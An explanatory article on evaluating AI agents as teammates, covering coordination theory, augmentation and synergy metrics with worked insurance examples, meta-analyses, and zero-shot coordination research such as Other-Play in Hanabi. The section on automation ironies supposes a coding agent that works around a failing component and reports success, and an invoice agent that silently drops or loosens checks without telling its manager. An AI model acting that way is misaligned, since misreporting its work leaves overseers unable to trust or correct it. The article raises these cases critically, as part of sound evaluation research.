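# Evaluating AI agents as teammates to people

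## Why an agent that works well alone can be a poor teammate

An AI agent is a software system that acts in a digital environment (it edits files, sends messages, runs other programs) to pursue a goal set by a person. Evaluating an agent as a teammate means measuring how well people and agents do a job together, rather than how well the agent does it alone. The subject grew out of the psychology of teams and human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines. It matters because many agents now produce work that a person has to check, correct or build on.

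Most published tests of AI are solo evaluations, in which an agent works on a task alone and gets a score, usually compared with that of a person or another agent that also worked alone. A team evaluation scores what one or more people and one or more agents achieve together. The two kinds of evaluation can give different results for the same agent. Suppose a coding agent rewrites a shared module overnight and every test passes. It would get full marks in a solo evaluation. But if a programmer was halfway through changing the same module, and now has to throw away a day's work and read several hundred unfamiliar lines, the pair may well have lost time.

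That was a failure of coordination, which means fitting one's actions, information and timing to a partner's. Other failures involve trust, a person's attitude that the agent will help them reach their goal in an uncertain situation. A programmer may merge the agent's mistakes because they trust it too much, or redo its work because they trust it too little. Partners also need a shared mental model, meaning a compatible understanding of the task, their roles and each other.

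### Teams and teammates

*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) borrows a definition of human teams from management science, in which a team is two or more individuals who perform tasks for an organisation, share at least one goal, interact socially, depend on each other's work and maintain roles and boundaries. For a machine to belong to a team, the paper requires it to have the authority to act, to communicate, to make its intent clear in its messages and to have a model of the task and the team that overlaps with the person's. The machine and the person must also be interdependent. Interdependence is the degree to which each partner's actions rely on what the other does. A human-AI team, then, is at least one person and at least one agent working interdependently towards a shared goal, and a teammate is a member of such a team.

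In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers by how the team members depended on one another, who led, how they communicated and how long the team lasted. They found five distinct types of team. In one study, a person and an AI system used facial recognition to decide whom to admit to a restricted building. In another, two people and an AI system worked on an aerial photography mission. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings transfer between such different set-ups, so an evaluator who reports a "team" result has to describe the team. In their view, current definitions also give researchers no way to tell a teammate from a tool.

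### From the ironies of automation to the team player

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which dealt mainly with industrial plants. She observed that designers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but then leave the operator the jobs they could not work out how to automate, which are watching the system and taking over when it fails. Automation makes both jobs harder, because people lose skills they seldom use and are bad at watching for long stretches for something that hardly ever happens. So the better the automation, the less prepared the operator is for the cases that still need a person. An engineer who leaves all routine changes to a coding agent is in much the same position. The agent gets stuck on the hardest faults, and the engineer must then repair code they did not write.

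Later researchers asked what a machine would need to avoid this. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that people must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily. Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, expanded this to four requirements for any joint activity, from which they developed ten challenges for designers. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, describe an accounts-payable agent that can illustrate the four requirements. It reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders, recommends approval or rejection and schedules routine payments, and a manager signs off before any money is paid out.

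The partners must first enter what Klein and colleagues call a Basic Compact, a mostly tacit agreement to work together, repair misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out. An invoice agent that cannot find a purchase order breaks this agreement if it sets the invoice aside without telling the manager.

Each partner must also be able to predict what the other will do in order to plan their own work. Klein and colleagues noticed that an agent that adapts more to its user may become less predictable to them. If the invoice agent starts to pass small price discrepancies because the manager approved several last month, the manager no longer knows whether a recommendation to approve means that the prices match.

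An agent is directable if others can change what it does as conditions and priorities change. When the manager learns that fraudsters may control a supplier's account, she needs to stop all payments to that supplier at once, including those the agent has already scheduled.

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share and keep up to date. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander telephoned a staff officer anyway, because the display did not show whether the officer had noticed the event. The invoice agent lacks common ground with the manager if it still checks prices against a contract that the manager renegotiated last week. Its memo will then be wrong, even though it is tidy and well argued.

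None of this raises an agent's score in a solo evaluation, and some of it may lower the score. Klein and colleagues describe aircraft automation that compensates for ice on a wing without telling the crew, who find out only when the system nears its limits and hands over a plane that is already hard to fly. A coding agent does something similar when it works around a failing component and reports success. This looks like competence if only the finished task is judged. Constant warnings wouldn't solve the problem, because alarms with fixed thresholds tend to go off too early or too late, and coordination takes everyone's time. The 2004 requirements are based on analysis of how people coordinate and on cases from aviation. An experiment would be needed to measure how much an agent's team performance suffers when it fails one of them.

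### GuessWhich

Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) ran an early experiment of this kind, reported in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, to test whether progress measured between two machines carries over to people. In their guessing game, GuessWhich, an agent called ALICE has access to a secret image. The human player sees a one-sentence description and a pool of similar images, asks ALICE nine questions, and then clicks on images until they find the right one. Teams that need fewer guesses are rated better.

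ALICE came in two versions. One had learned to imitate the answers people give in recorded conversations about images. The other had additional reinforcement learning, in which it answered questions from an AI trying to identify a secret image and was rewarded for good exchanges. Das and colleagues had earlier found that, in AI pairs, this extra training improved the questioner's average ranking of the secret image from roughly 1,000th to roughly 500th in a pool of about 10,000 images.

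The advantage disappeared in games with people. Chattopadhyay and colleagues recruited paid online workers until 28 had completed ten games with each version, 560 games in all. Players needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the simpler ALICE and 7.19 with the retrained one, a difference that chance would easily produce (p = 0.44). Players also rated the two versions about equally on accuracy, fluency and four other qualities.

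Much of the gain from retraining may have been in the questioner, the half of the AI pair that a human player replaces. Das and colleagues had retrained both the questioner and the answerer, ALICE. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues had the AI questioners play GuessWhich, the retrained questioner needed 4.7 guesses and the older one between 5.3 and 5.6, while swapping one ALICE for the other made almost no difference. These results complicate the usual conclusion that the retrained ALICE was better with machines and no better with people, because ALICE may have improved little in the first place. The AI pair's score did not show which partner had improved, so it would have misled anyone who used it to choose an ALICE for human users.

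*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) found a related result in current language models. It tested models on seven work tasks, both at producing the deliverable and at writing guidance for a weaker model that produced it. The model that was best at doing the work was not the best at helping on five of the seven tasks. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no guidance than with guidance from any of the models tested. The ranking could differ for human recipients, because the recipient here was a language model and a panel of language models judged the outputs. Still, skill at a task did not guarantee skill at helping with it, even without a recipient who was tired, distracted or suspicious of the advice.

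### The case for testing people and agents together

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, want the whole field to change its habits. They propose centaur evaluations, in which a person and an AI system solve a task jointly. The designer of such an evaluation must specify who the person is and what training they get, what interface the two share, and how to score the outcome. The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, expresses the result as a production function from economics:

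Y = f(K, L)

Here Y = f(K, L) is the performance of the team, K is the computing budget and L is the minutes of human time. The person alone achieves f(0, L), and the AI system alone achieves f(K, 0). The derivative ∂f/∂L is what one more minute of human time adds. It deserves more attention than it gets, because a developer can raise f(K, L) by building a system that does everything, while ∂f/∂L falls towards zero.

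Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar proposal because they worry about where AI development is heading. They argue that researchers build what benchmarks reward, and that solo benchmarks reward systems that replace people, which can lower wages and displace workers. The same benchmarks neglect abilities that a partner needs, such as asking a clarifying question, admitting uncertainty or helping the person learn. They cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which maximising an AI system's own accuracy could make the human-AI team less useful, because people found the more complex model harder to predict. They also point out that tests of whether a model could help someone design a biological weapon already measure a person and a model together, and that testing the model alone would greatly underestimate the danger.

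The argument about measurement is stronger than the one about the economy because researchers can run a trial to test whether solo scores predict team scores. The argument about the economy also depends on the premise that benchmarks have real influence on whether firms replace workers or equip them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that in existing economic models this choice depends on prices and policy, and that the models seldom include leaderboards.

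The most obvious objection to testing agents with people is cost. Testers have to obtain ethical approval, recruit participants and pay them, and they cannot rerun the study every time the model changes. Kulveit and colleagues answer that laboratories could share platforms and recruit through crowdsourcing, and that medicine long ago developed a market for finding trial participants. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that testing a new model with people would cost only about $10,000, given a regularly refreshed set of roughly 50 tasks. That is a rough estimate, and a trial with surgeons or pilots would cost far more.

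People also vary in skill, motivation and strategy, which makes results noisy and hard to reproduce. Psychologists have long dealt with this by having each participant work under several conditions, recruiting enough participants and reporting who they were. Kulveit and colleagues add that an evaluator can score how well an agent adapts to different users, which makes the variation part of the test. They are more concerned that some people are better at working with AI than others, because until researchers can measure that skill, they may credit an agent with results that are due to its users.

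The complaint that all this is just human-computer interaction is partly right. That field has well-tested questionnaires and observation methods for trust, mental effort and shared awareness, and an evaluator who plans one trial with sixty people can use them. But these methods need surveys, trained observers or participants who think aloud, so they don't work for a leaderboard that receives hundreds of remote, often anonymous submissions. For that, someone would have to extract signals from interaction logs and prove that they measure what they are supposed to, which nobody has done yet.

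Kulveit and colleagues do not propose to abolish solo evaluation. They arrange testing in three tiers:

1. Solo benchmarks screen for basic capability. They are fast and cheap, and there is little sense in recruiting people to work with an agent that cannot do the task.
2. Surrogate team tests replace the human partner with a stand-in, such as a language model trained on records of human behaviour, so that developers can try out many designs for the collaboration.
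3. Trials with real participants are for systems close to deployment, or for setting a baseline in a new field of work.

Surrogates cannot replace the trial, because current ones probably underrepresent users' fatigue, bias, emotion and variety. The solo test is still needed too. A self-driving car has to drive safely by itself, however well it hands over to a person at its limits. And without the AI system's own score, f(K, 0), nobody can tell whether the person added anything to the joint score, f(K, L). The first study that Kulveit and colleagues suggest includes both kinds of test. Developers would fix real issues from open-source software alone, with an AI system in real time, or with one that works separately and reports back. In a fourth condition, the AI system would work alone.

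### The dispute over the word "teammate"

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is the best-known critic of calling AI agents "teammates" and prefers the term "supertools". In a passage quoted in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), Shneiderman writes that the teammate metaphor "seems to encourage designers to emulate human abilities" when they should exploit what computers do differently. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), Shneiderman's tool language also aims to make clear who is responsible for the result, whereas talk of teammates suggests that agency, and with it blame, is spread across the group. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) interprets Shneiderman's position as allowing the teammate metaphor so long as people keep the final authority.

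Those who defend the word "teammate" say that "tool" fails to describe some machines. Lyons and colleagues compare an autopilot with an autonomous drone that flies as a fighter pilot's wingman. The pilot sets the autopilot's heading much as one picks a floor in a lift, and can easily verify that it works. The drone chooses its own actions in a fight, and the pilot has to rely on it without checking each one. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, go further, arguing that people should see AI as a genuine teammate if collaboration is to improve. Klein and colleagues did much to popularise the idea of the machine as team player, but in 2004 they thought that no foreseeable automation could fully enter into the agreement that people make with each other. They thought an agent might one day join a team as a young child or a novice does.

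Wiles and colleagues have tested the responsibility complaint in an experiment. In a preliminary draft of March 2026, they report that 23% of the 1,261 managers they surveyed work in organisations that list AI agents on their organisational charts. In the experiment, 813 managers from human resources and finance had 20 minutes to find errors planted in up to five documents. Managers in the same line of work saw the same documents, and only the stated author differed: an AI tool that the manager had used, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex.

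The label made no detectable difference across all managers, but it did among those whose organisations already list agents on the organisation chart. Their review accuracy, a score that combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right, fell from 0.44 with the AI tool to about 0.37 with the AI employee, a drop of roughly 16%. They were also 22 percentage points more likely to ask for a further review, and they assigned 9 points less of the responsibility for the documents to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system. Accuracy did not decline comparably with the human employee's name. However, if this subgroup made up 23% of the experiment's participants, as it did in the survey, it had fewer than 200 people across three conditions, so the finding needs to be replicated.

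The result supports about half of Shneiderman's argument. The label alone changed little, but when the employer also put the agent on the org chart, people seem to have felt less responsible for checking the work. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, reports that at one company with an agent named Kevin, the question after an error is "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" In an interview with Dunham (2026), *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for what it does. Evaluators should introduce the agent with the same wording in every condition and publish that wording with the results, because it can change how carefully participants check the agent's work.

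## Choosing the task and the comparison

An agent can only show that it is a good teammate on a job that gives the partners a reason to work together. An evaluator can seldom tell from the job's name whether it does. "Handling insurance claims" might mean that an analyst and an agent regularly correct each other, or that the agent processes the claims while the analyst just clicks a button. The evaluator therefore has to break the job into its steps before recruiting anyone.

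### Who can do what, and who can help

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) developed a method for this called interdependence analysis. They built it for engineers who design robots to work with human operators, but evaluators can use it just as well. It rests on a distinction between hard and soft interdependence. Interdependence is hard when one partner lacks something the job requires, as when a robot has no means of opening a door. It is soft when a partner could manage alone but does better with help, such as a warning or a progress report. Johnson and colleagues write that, in their experience, soft interdependence often separates great teams from good ones.

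The analyst fills in a table that starts with the job's subtasks and the knowledge, skills and resources each one requires. For each subtask, the analyst treats one team member as the performer and rates whether that member can do it reliably, can do it but sometimes fails, can do only part of it, or cannot do it at all. The analyst rates every other member as a helper, who may be unable to help, may make the work more reliable or faster, or may be indispensable. The analyst then swaps the roles and repeats the ratings, because a person who helps an agent needs different things from a person whom the agent helps.

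The last step is to work out what the partners must be able to observe, predict and direct for the help to work. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a robot that steers around obstacles but sometimes misjudges whether it could drive over one. A person could judge this from a picture. To help, the person has to see the obstacle, the robot has to ask reliably before it moves on, and the answer has to change what the robot does.

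The table below applies the method to an invented job in which an analyst and an agent use the documents in a file to decide whether an insurer should pay a claim.

| Subtask | Who can do it | How the other can help | What they must observe, predict and direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract dates, amounts and the cause of the loss | Agent, fast and reliably; analyst, slowly | Analyst reads handwriting that the agent misreads | Analyst sees the scanned passage behind each entry and can correct it |
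| Find the policy clause that applies | Both, with some errors | Each catches clauses that the other missed | Analyst sees the clause, knows that the agent flags ambiguous wording, and can have it try another clause |
| Judge whether the account of the loss is plausible | Analyst, fairly reliably; agent, less so | Agent finds similar past claims | Agent receives the analyst's doubts; analyst can ask for a different comparison |
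| Decide to pay or refuse | Both, with some errors | Each challenges the other's decision | Analyst sees the agent's reasons and can overrule it |

Johnson and colleagues used their own method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. For a task with a fire hose, they first recorded a successful grasp as a script and played it back. The script kept failing because the robot could not detect whether it had a proper grip, and the fully automated sequence gave the operator no chance to check. They then let the operator step through the script, and eventually also change, repeat or skip steps. In five runs they used about 50 scripts, and only half of these ran without the operator intervening. The team recovered from all eight script failures.

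The team won with 52 of 60 points, against 39 for the runner-up. One competition cannot show how much of the win was due to the method and how much to the engineers' skill. Evaluators can still learn from the failed script, because automating one subtask removed the check on another. An update to an agent can have the same effect, so the table needs revising whenever the agent changes.

### Tasks that one partner can finish alone

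Either partner can do every subtask in the claims table, so one partner could do the whole job and the team could score well without any teamwork.

*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in Overcooked, a cooking game that researchers use to test cooperation. Two players collect onions, fill a pot and serve soup. In some kitchens neither player can finish a soup alone, which is called required cooperation. In others, one player can do all the cooking while the other stands idle, and the pair may score about as well as two players who pass onions across the counter. A person may even work harder to make up for an agent that contributes nothing, and the agent then gets credit for a high team score.

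Training makes such agents more likely. Passing an onion helps only if the partner picks it up, so an agent that learns from the score alone seldom tries it and learns to work alone. It may then ignore a person who offers to cooperate. Biswas and colleagues measured interdependence from the players' recorded actions and found that a high score was not a reliable sign of close cooperation.

Evaluators should not use only tasks that need both partners, because both solo scores on those tasks are zero and any success counts as an improvement. On such tasks, the evaluator can still compare the agent with a different agent, or with a human partner in the same role. Tasks with soft interdependence, which each partner can attempt alone but may do better with the other's help, allow a more informative comparison. To interpret the team's score on these tasks, the evaluator needs to know what each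 partner would have achieved alone.

### Three conditions and two differences

A full comparison has three conditions: the person alone, the agent alone, and both together, on the same cases and with the same scoring. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, write H for the performance of the person alone, AI for that of the AI system alone and HAI for that of the combination. Two differences then matter:

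Augmentation = HAI − H

Synergy = HAI − max(H, AI)

Here max(H, AI) is the higher of the two solo scores. Augmentation is how much better the person does with the agent than without it, and synergy is how much better the team does than its better member does alone. Many papers call positive synergy "complementarity".

Suppose the insurer tests two agents on 200 closed claims for which a panel of senior examiners has established the right decision. In the team condition, the agent recommends a decision and an analyst makes it. These are the numbers of correct decisions:

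| | With agent A | With agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 140 | 140 |
| Agent alone | 168 | 156 |
| Team | 166 | 172 |
| Augmentation | +26 | +32 |
| Synergy | −2 | +16 |

Agent A gets 12 more claims right than Agent B when each works alone, but B is the better teammate. B's team gets six more claims right than A's team, and four more than A does alone. An insurer that ran only the solo test would buy A. If it instead compared each team only with the analysts working unaided, it would choose B, but it would also consider A's team a success, even though A gets two more claims right without the analysts.

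Experiments measure performance in all sorts of units, such as correct diagnoses, minutes or marks for an essay. To combine them, researchers convert each difference into a number without units called Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / SD

M₁ and M₂ are the averages of the two groups being compared. SD is their pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the group averages. J corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences, and is slightly below 1 (about 0.98 with 20 people in each group). For measures where lower is better, such as errors or time, reviewers reverse the sign so that a positive g always means an improvement. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

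Agent B raises the analysts' accuracy from 70% to 86%, a gain of 16 percentage points. If individual analysts' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, g is about 0.8. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the same gain gives a g of about 1.6. A large g may therefore reflect participants with similar scores rather than a large practical benefit, so evaluators should also publish the raw scores.

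### What experiments have found on average

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combines 1,955 such effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers about people working with generative AI. AI agents find and screen the papers, extract the numbers, and repeat the process as new studies appear. As of October 26, 2026, people did clearly better with AI than without it, with an average augmentation of g = 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61).

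Only 171 of the effect sizes come with a test of the AI alone. Among these, average synergy was g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18, so on average, teams did worse than their better member. Without eight outlying experiments, the average was −0.20. The averages for augmentation and synergy describe largely different studies, because only 54 of the 451 experiments that measured augmentation also measured synergy.

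Teams beat the unaided person by a wide margin only when the AI alone was stronger than the person alone. Both augmentation and synergy were higher when the partners divided the labour, for example by handling different subtasks. This fits interdependence analysis, but it doesn't prove that dividing the work causes the improvement, because researchers may divide the labour mainly on tasks that split well. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory because they examined each factor separately and did not correct for the number of comparisons.

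The same three researchers reached a similar result in their 2024 review. It covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older, non-generative AI. Augmentation was 0.64 and synergy was −0.23. When the person working alone did better than the AI alone, the team did better than either (g = 0.46). When the AI alone did better than the person, the team did worse than the AI (g = −0.54).

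Two tasks from one of those experiments illustrate the difference. Both used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, and people with AI 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

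The drop from −0.23 to −0.35 does not show that collaboration is getting worse. The confidence intervals overlap, and the two reviews share almost no studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. The newer review does show that generative AI has not made synergy the normal result.

There are other reasons for caution. Smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, a pattern that can arise when journals prefer positive results. The automated extraction has been checked only on samples of 30 papers at each stage. Because peer review takes time, many of the AI systems in the published experiments are older than those now in use. Most importantly for an evaluator, more than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The average is therefore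 a poor forecast for any particular team, and the insurer would still need to run its own three conditions.

### How a team can beat both its members

A team can improve on its better member only if the other member is sometimes right when the better one is wrong. Agent A makes 32 errors on the 200 claims. If the analysts got the same 32 wrong, the team could get at most 168 right by choosing between the two answers. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10 claims (0.30 × 0.16 × 200), and a team that always picked the right partner would score 190. The same calculation for agent B gives 187.

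The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, made by people and AI systems, of over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than medical professionals or AI alone, because people and AI made systematically different errors that cancelled each other out. These were collective decisions, but a single doctor who consults an AI system has to decide which of two conflicting answers to believe.

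Even teams that beat both of their members achieve only part of the possible gain from working together. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) examines three tasks on which teams did better than either the person or the AI alone. On one, people alone were right 87.7% of the time, the AI 84.0% and the team 91.2%. A team that always used the AI's answer when it was correct, and the person's unaided answer otherwise, would have scored higher. Across the three tasks, the real teams achieved 38%, 36% and 21% of that possible gain over their better member. On all 23 questions that the AI got wrong, the teams did worse than people working alone.

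*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that an obvious way to settle disagreements, following the more confident partner, can fail even if both partners are perfectly calibrated. A partner is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims it considers 80% likely to be fraudulent are in fact fraudulent. The following invented set of 100 claims shows how this can happen.

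| Analyst's estimate of fraud | Agent's estimate of fraud | Number of claims | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 60 | All fraudulent |
| 80% | 40% | 15 | None fraudulent |
| 40% | 80% | 15 | None fraudulent |
| 40% | 40% | 10 | All fraudulent |

The analyst estimates an 80% chance of fraud for 75 claims, of which 60 are fraudulent, and a 40% chance for 25 claims, of which 10 are fraudulent. The analyst's and the agent's estimates are all perfectly calibrated. Each partner alone classifies 75 claims correctly. But if they follow the more confident partner whenever they disagree, they get all 30 disagreements wrong and classify only 60 claims correctly. Averaging their estimates gives the same result.

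Peng and colleagues show that the problem affects every fixed rule for turning calibrated estimates into a yes-or-no decision. Unless the rule practically always follows the same partner, in some situations it does worse than the less accurate of the two. The one exception is a partner who is completely certain. This suggests a cautious division of roles in which one partner decides and the other overrules only obvious mistakes. Being 95% sure is not enough, because a partner may be right 95% of the time overall but much less often when the other disagrees.

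The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not mean that teams will usually fail. Partners can do better if their errors are independent or if they have learned from past cases which partner tends to be right in which kinds of case. In the invented set, a team that had learned to trust the less confident partner in disagreements would get 90 claims right. An analyst therefore needs more than the agent's confidence score, namely experience or a record of the agent's mistakes in the kinds of case where the two disagree.

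Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive exact conditions for synergy from the pattern of right and wrong answers. When the team keeps every answer on which the partners agree, it beats the agent only if the person, in overruling the agent, corrects more errors than they introduce. It beats the person only if following the agent corrects more of the person's errors than it introduces. The team has synergy if it meets both conditions. Assuming the analysts kept every answer on which they and the agent agreed, agent A's analysts introduced two more errors than they corrected, while agent B's analysts corrected 16 more than they introduced. Only a case-by-case count would show how often they did each.

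Campagner and colleagues tested their conditions on seven clinical studies, most of them with simulated AI, in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Three of the studies showed synergy. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who did more harm than good when they overruled it. In a study of knee scans, radiologists who kept their own diagnosis over the AI's were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 76% for their first diagnoses and 80% for the AI.

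The paper calls this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Its counts suggest instead that clinicians deferred to the AI too rarely, perhaps because they had already committed to a diagnosis. In all four studies, clinicians who were wrong when the AI was right kept their answer more often than they changed it, by 238 to 46 in the knee study.

### Is synergy the right bar?

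If an employer can use the agent alone, synergy is a natural standard, since there is little reason to pay for a team that does worse than one of its members. Even then, the insurer should compare all its options. Agent B's team gets four more of the 200 claims right than agent A does alone, and the insurer has to decide whether that gain is worth the analysts' time.

Often the employer cannot let the agent work alone, because the law or professional rules require a person to make the decision and answer for it. Vaccaro and colleagues consider augmentation an appropriate measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons prevent full automation. By that measure, both of the insurer's teams improve on the analysts alone, and B's is the better of the two.

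The size of a shortfall also matters. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as something a team either achieves or does not. A pass mark based on this would put agent A's team, which falls two claims short, in the same class as a team that falls 40 short.

Accuracy also treats all errors as equal. Suppose that wrongly refusing a claim costs the insurer $10,000 in appeals and compensation, and wrongly paying one costs $2,000. If 12 of agent A's 32 errors are wrongful refusals, its errors cost $160,000. If its team makes 34 errors but only four are wrongful refusals, they cost $100,000. The team has negative synergy in accuracy but is still the better choice. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that weigh errors by their expected cost, particularly in fields such as radiology and bail decisions, where rare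 errors can have serious consequences.

Augmentation also has a weakness as a standard when people must answer for the result, because a team can meet it without the person checking the agent's work. An analyst who approved everything agent A recommended without checking it would get 168 claims right, 28 more than the analysts get alone and two more than the real team. The insurer would record a large augmentation and have a signature on every file.

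## Testing the agent with artificial partners before people

Before running a trial with people, evaluators can catch some bad teammates by pairing the agent with older versions of itself, agents from other developers, simple rule-following programs, or language models that play the person's part. These are the surrogate tests in the middle tier of Kulveit and colleagues' scheme. Their results depend heavily on which partners the evaluator picks.

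### Joining a team of strangers

A locum doctor who starts on an unfamiliar ward has to be useful to colleagues at once. Researchers call this ad hoc teamwork, which means cooperating with partners one has not trained or planned with. Stone, Kaminka, Kraus and Rosenschein set it as a challenge for AI research in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), and proposed a way to compare two agents as newcomers. The evaluator chooses a set of tasks and a pool of possible teammates, and then repeats four steps:

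1. Draw a task at random.
2. Draw a team at random from the pool, and keep it only if its expected score on the task reaches a set minimum.
3. Remove one member of the team at random.
4. Put one agent in the empty place and record the team's score, then do the same with the other agent, keeping the task and the teammates unchanged.

After many rounds, the agent with the higher total score is the better ad hoc teammate. Both agents take the same places on the same teams and do the same tasks, so neither benefits from an easier task or stronger teammates. The minimum score excludes teams that would fail no matter who joined them.

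The result holds only for the tasks and the pool of partners used in the test. Suppose the insurer tests its two claims agents in teams with other claims software, and every program in the pool records uncertainty in a comment field. An agent that reads only that field will look like an excellent teammate in the test, but it will miss doubts that an analyst raises by email.

### Self-play, cross-play and the ten levers

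Zero-shot coordination is a narrower problem than ad hoc teamwork. The agent must cooperate with an independently trained partner at their first meeting. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) explain the difference in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent can usually learn about its teammates as they work, and the teammates may be of any kind. In zero-shot coordination, the agent's strategy is fixed during training, and its partner's developers also prepared their agent to work with a stranger.

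Two scores measure how well this goes. Let A₁ and A₂ be the strategies that training run A produces for the two players in a game, and let B₁ and B₂ be those from a separate run B. J(x, y) is the average score when x plays with y.

Self-play: SP(A) = J(A₁, A₂)

Cross-play: XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

The cross-play score for two agents that did not train together is the average over both ways of assigning them to the two player positions. Researchers usually report the mean of this score over all pairs of separate runs of the same training method. If agents score high in self-play but low in cross-play, much of their self-play score comes from conventions they share only with their training partner.

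Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they receive its reward; otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers have a reward of 1.0 and one has a reward of 0.9. The levers have no numbers or positions, so the players can tell them apart only by their rewards.

Agents that train together soon settle on one of the nine better levers and get the maximum self-play score of 1.0. Agents from another run also settle on one of the nine, but it matches the first run's choice only one time in nine, so cross-play averages about 0.11. If both strangers chose the odd lever instead, they would get 0.9 every time, because there is only one such lever. Self-play training never settles on that lever, since a pair that trains together can score 1.0 with any of the others. Ranking agents by self-play would therefore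 favour those that fail with a new partner eight times out of nine.

The odd lever is a safe choice even if many strangers don't reason this way. Suppose a share p of them choose it and the rest spread evenly over the other nine. The odd lever then pays 0.9p on average and any other lever pays (1 − p)/9, so the odd lever is better when p exceeds about 11%.

People can also draw on shared associations with places and names, which this game removes. Hu and colleagues mention a classic puzzle in which two friends lose each other in New York and must guess where to meet. People can often solve such puzzles because of these associations. If the levers were numbered, two people might both choose number 1, while an agent that had learned to ignore labels would choose the lever that differs from the rest.

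### Three ways to train a compatible partner

Much of the research on zero-shot coordination uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's cards but their own. They build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use one of a limited supply of hints to tell a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game.

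Because hints in Hanabi are scarce, good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning, and strangers misread the extra meaning. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learning agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when paired. Hu and colleagues found two agents, trained by the same method, that attached different meanings to the same colour hint. One used it to mean "discard your first card", and the other understood it as "play your second card".

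Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced, makes such private codes useless during training:

1. The researcher lists the game's symmetries, which are changes of label that leave the game the same. In Hanabi, these are the 120 ways to rearrange the five colours.
2. Before each practice game, each player receives its own random rearrangement, so one player's red may be the other's blue.
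3. The players then train on their joint score as usual.

Ordinary self-play maximises J(A₁, A₂), while Other-Play maximises the average of J(A₁, φ(A₂)) over all relabellings φ. Under Other-Play, a code in which red means "discard" fails because the partner sees another colour. In the lever game, relabelling shuffles the nine equal levers, so an agent that picks a favourite among them matches its partner only one time in nine. Relabelling doesn't move the 0.9 lever, so training leads the agent to choose it.

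In Hanabi, a leading self-play method scored 23.97 with its training partner and 2.52 in cross-play. Adding Other-Play left the self-play score almost unchanged, at 23.93, and raised the cross-play score to 15.32. When the agents were also trained to predict whether their own cards were playable, the cross-play score was 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three (p = 0.004).

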